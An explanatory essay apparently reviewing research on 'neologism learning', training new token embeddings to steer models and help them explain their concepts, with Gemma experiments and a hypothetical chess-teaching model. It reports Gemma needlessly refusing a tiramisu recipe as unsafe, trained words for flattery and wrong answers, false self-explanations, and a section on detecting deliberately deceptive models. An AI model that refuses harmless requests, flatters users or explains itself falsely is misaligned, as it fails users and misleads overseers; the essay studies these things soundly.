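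A new word also needs a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply again, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. Successful words fall in between, though some, like "doomscroll", are more precise than others, like "vibe". For AlphaZero, a full record of the network's calculations is too detailed to help a player, and the remark that it will give up material for a better position is too general. This criterion is sensible but doesn't help much in finding new words, because only later use shows whether a word was worth having.

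Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may always be able to replace a new word, but point out how tedious it would be to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Short words also combine easily, as in "houseboat". These are good reasons to abbreviate a description that somebody already has, but we don't have descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms, and a new word for one of these would be only a label.

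Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap to widen rather than close by itself as models become superhuman, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such models can do. They don't think a complete map of a network's parts would be enough either. Biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't meaningfully understand it.

### Training a single word

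A language model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to the vocabulary as a single token and set its embedding to random numbers or to the embedding of an existing word. They then train only this embedding, using prompts that contain the new word. Each prompt $x$ comes with a chosen response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a rejected response $y_r$ that doesn't.

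Later experiments used a loss that depends on how much more likely each response has become since the start of training:

$$\Delta(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a response now, $p_0$ is its probability at the start, and $\beta$ is a constant, such as 0.2. At the start, both values of $\Delta$ are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If $\Delta$ reaches 5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.44. If the chosen response stays at 0 and the rejected one falls to −10, the loss is still 0.82. To get a low loss, the model therefore has to make the chosen response more likely, not just the rejected one less likely.

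Nothing else in the model changes, so a prompt without the new word produces the same output probabilities as before. Users can put the word into an ordinary sentence when they need it.

### Length, variety and a model's own taste

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. In requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words", they replaced "ensure" with a new word and trained it on responses of the right length. Many of Gemma's responses to the test questions met the length limits with the new word, while none did without it.

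Another word stood for variety. For training data, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write several responses to each question, each different from the ones before. They tested the word on a game in which Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69 percent of the time. Standard Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20 percent chance. The new word made the guesses much more varied, although the training data didn't consist of number games.

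Both words convey human concepts to a machine. To convey a machine's concept to people, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word, good$_M$, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good$_M$" responses and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good$_M$" ones. In one response to the second request, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. From such examples, a person can learn that Gemma gives low scores to refusals and high scores to effusive language.

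It isn't clear that the word good$_M$ was necessary for this, because anyone could have noticed the same things by reading the responses that Gemma scored highest and lowest. Comparing good$_M$ with the ordinary word "good" would also help show how much the two differ.

### Seven simple concepts

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the technique more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma 3. They trained one word for each of seven concepts, using 2,100 examples per word, and tested it on 100 new questions. The score is the share of the gap between normal behaviour and the training data that the word closes:

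$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training data} - \text{normal score}}$$

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, the training data for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2, and answers with the new word averaged 1.9. The word therefore closed 98 percent of the gap between the normal answers and the training data (41.0 of 41.7 sentences). The table also shows how well Gemma's own descriptions of the words worked when used instead of the words.

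| Concept | New word (%) | Long description (%) | Best synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The new words clearly work, but all seven concepts already have names. The researchers created the training data by giving a language model instructions such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible", so the obvious baseline is to give Gemma the same instructions.

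Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions in another model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and the instruction 94.8 percent. For answers suitable for children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7 percent against the new word's 69.2 percent. Using both new words in one prompt reduced the child-friendliness score to 23.4 percent, which is a problem for an approach whose advantages include combining words. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations when they trained each word in several different sentences.

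A new word may be more useful when the ordinary one is ambiguous or unfamiliar to the model. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) trained new words from definitions alone. One stood for recasting, in which a language teacher corrects a pupil by repeating the sentence without the mistake. Given the new word, Llama 3.1 8B recast 62 percent of the answers that contained mistakes, compared with 17 percent when given the word "recasting". Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised the share to 94 percent, but the model also "corrected" 90 percent of the answers that had no mistakes, compared with 54 percent with the new word.

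The same study shows that one word can hold little detail. Sastre and Rosá trained a word on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, an invented landmark in Montevideo. The model then treated the word as the name of a famous tower in Uruguay, but made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article.

The concept in these experiments that comes closest to an unnamed machine concept is one Hewitt and colleagues call "likely". The word stands for responses to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference response. People have no simple rule for recognising such responses. When the prompt contained the new word, 67 percent of Gemma's responses met the condition, compared with 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. This is good evidence that a word can carry a concept that is hard to explain in an instruction. But the paper gives Gemma's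 descriptions only for the seven simple concepts, so it doesn't show whether a person could learn anything about "likely" by asking Gemma.

### Asking a model what its word means

Gemma could often describe the new words when asked, even though it was never given definitions of them. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. They check the descriptions with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measures whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

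Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. These results led them to the idea of a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models as the new word does but seems to people to have an unrelated meaning.

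*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on this work, suggests that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, since it produces the same terse tone. The tone may match, but answers with "lack" still averaged 15.8 sentences, not one. Another of Gemma's suggestions, "text", reduced the average to 17.7 sentences, while "record" had no effect. A test with random nouns would show how unusual the effect of "lack" is. Gemma's full answer also shows that a useful suggestion can evidently come with a completely false explanation. Gemma wrote that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and then listed synonyms for that.

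Many of the other synonyms seem to come from how the researchers set up the words. The words for flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" all started with the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for them included "unrivaled" and "unique", "small" and "tiny", and "solitary" and "alone". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that finds objects in pictures. When that paper's researchers asked the model what their trained tokens meant, it usually described the blank space the tokens had started with.

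For longer descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini turn the answers into one instruction. These instructions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves. However, Gemini could have used the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content. When asked what flattering responses were like, Gemma incorrectly described them as "a deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking". But it praised the user's intelligence in other answers, and Gemini's instruction began with a compliment to the user. Gemini may therefore have based the instruction more on Gemma's behaviour than on anything Gemma had learned about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the word "like".

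The description for wrong answers shows a weakness in plug-in evaluation. The training data consisted of answers that were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. Gemini's instruction was to reply with a random word or a string of characters, avoiding complete sentences. It scored 127 percent, more than the new word, because gibberish is not a correct answer, but the instruction describes a different behaviour. Two meanings fit the same test, which makes this a clear case of Quine's "gavagai" problem, which *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) applies to machines. Comparing the responses in other ways, such as whether they contain complete sentences, would have separated the two meanings.

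### Learning a chess concept through conversation

An accurate description helps only if a person can understand it. Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which the model teaches the user through conversation. The model offers explanations without being asked, and the user's understanding of the model is a goal in itself.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It uses a chess concept that has no human name, which they call "super_chess_37". Its conversation with a player shows that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The model then sets puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone. The player can ask questions along the way, whereas the four grandmasters could not ask why the bishop shouldn't go straight to e3.

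The test is whether the player can predict the concept in new cases. Let $f$ be the function that says whether the concept is present. For a new position $x_i$, the player gives an answer $\hat{c}_i$, and the score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of positions where } \hat{c}_i = f(x_i)}{\text{number of positions}}$$

Suppose a player sees 40 new positions, half of which contain the concept, and classifies 30 of them (75 percent) correctly. Someone guessing would do at least this well only about 0.1 percent of the time. The player should also take a similar test before the lessons, in case they already knew the concept.

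This test could solve a problem with the grandmaster study, where players may have learned only to expect strange moves. If the best moves were also strange in the positions without the concept, that expectation wouldn't help, and players would have to recognise what distinguishes this concept from the others. But a player, like a probe, could still succeed by using a shortcut, so the test should include positions where the shortcut and the concept lead to different answers.

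Someone may recognise a concept but be unable to use it. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the end result when nobody can compute $f$, for example by checking whether the player's Elo rating rises. A rise would be evidence that the lessons were useful, but it could have other causes, such as ordinary practice. Researchers could use both measures for AlphaZero's concepts, because the concept vectors provide an $f$. The example remains hypothetical, since Kim and colleagues report no experiment with such a system.

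### Control without understanding

A new word can change a model's behaviour without teaching the people who use it anything. For example, the word "likely" can change a model's responses, but a person who uses it may not know what makes one response more probable than another. Hewitt and colleagues concede in their position paper that neologisms don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, for example by asking for answers that are good$_M$ but short and checking that the answers are both short and good.

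That standard is reasonable for a tool but too low for the claim that people have learned a machine concept, because the model is the only learner in these experiments. Even as a tool, a new word may have no advantage over plain language. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a new word to mark a setting in which a model was allowed to misbehave, hoping that it would behave well elsewhere. Similar prompts without the word still triggered bad behaviour, and an ordinary instruction worked better overall.

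### Can the teacher be trusted?

A cooperative model may still explain itself incorrectly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare models to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't state the rules. They suggest that the user and the model can work out the concept together, with the user proposing new cases and both looking at what the model does. This is more reliable than accepting the model's account, because the evidence comes from its behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) recommends checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, and warns that better descriptions may lead people to trust a model too much.

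Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. Kim and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. For models that might deceive, they suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers change a model's activations while asking it to explain the effects. To deceive them, the model would have to give a false explanation that matched what they could see inside it. They also expect long conversations to make contradictions more likely. The first suggestion is better, because researchers can check an intervention independently, while a more capable model would probably find it easier to avoid contradicting itself.

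Conversations are also hard to compare. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes results hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues also list this concern. They propose that the model write a summary at the end for others to check, and that language models replace people in early tests, because studies with people are slow and expensive.

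The word "lack" shows why such stand-ins are risky. Gemini responded to it much as Gemma did, so it would have passed as a good explanation of brevity in a test with Gemini as the student, even though most people wouldn't know what "a lack answer" meant.
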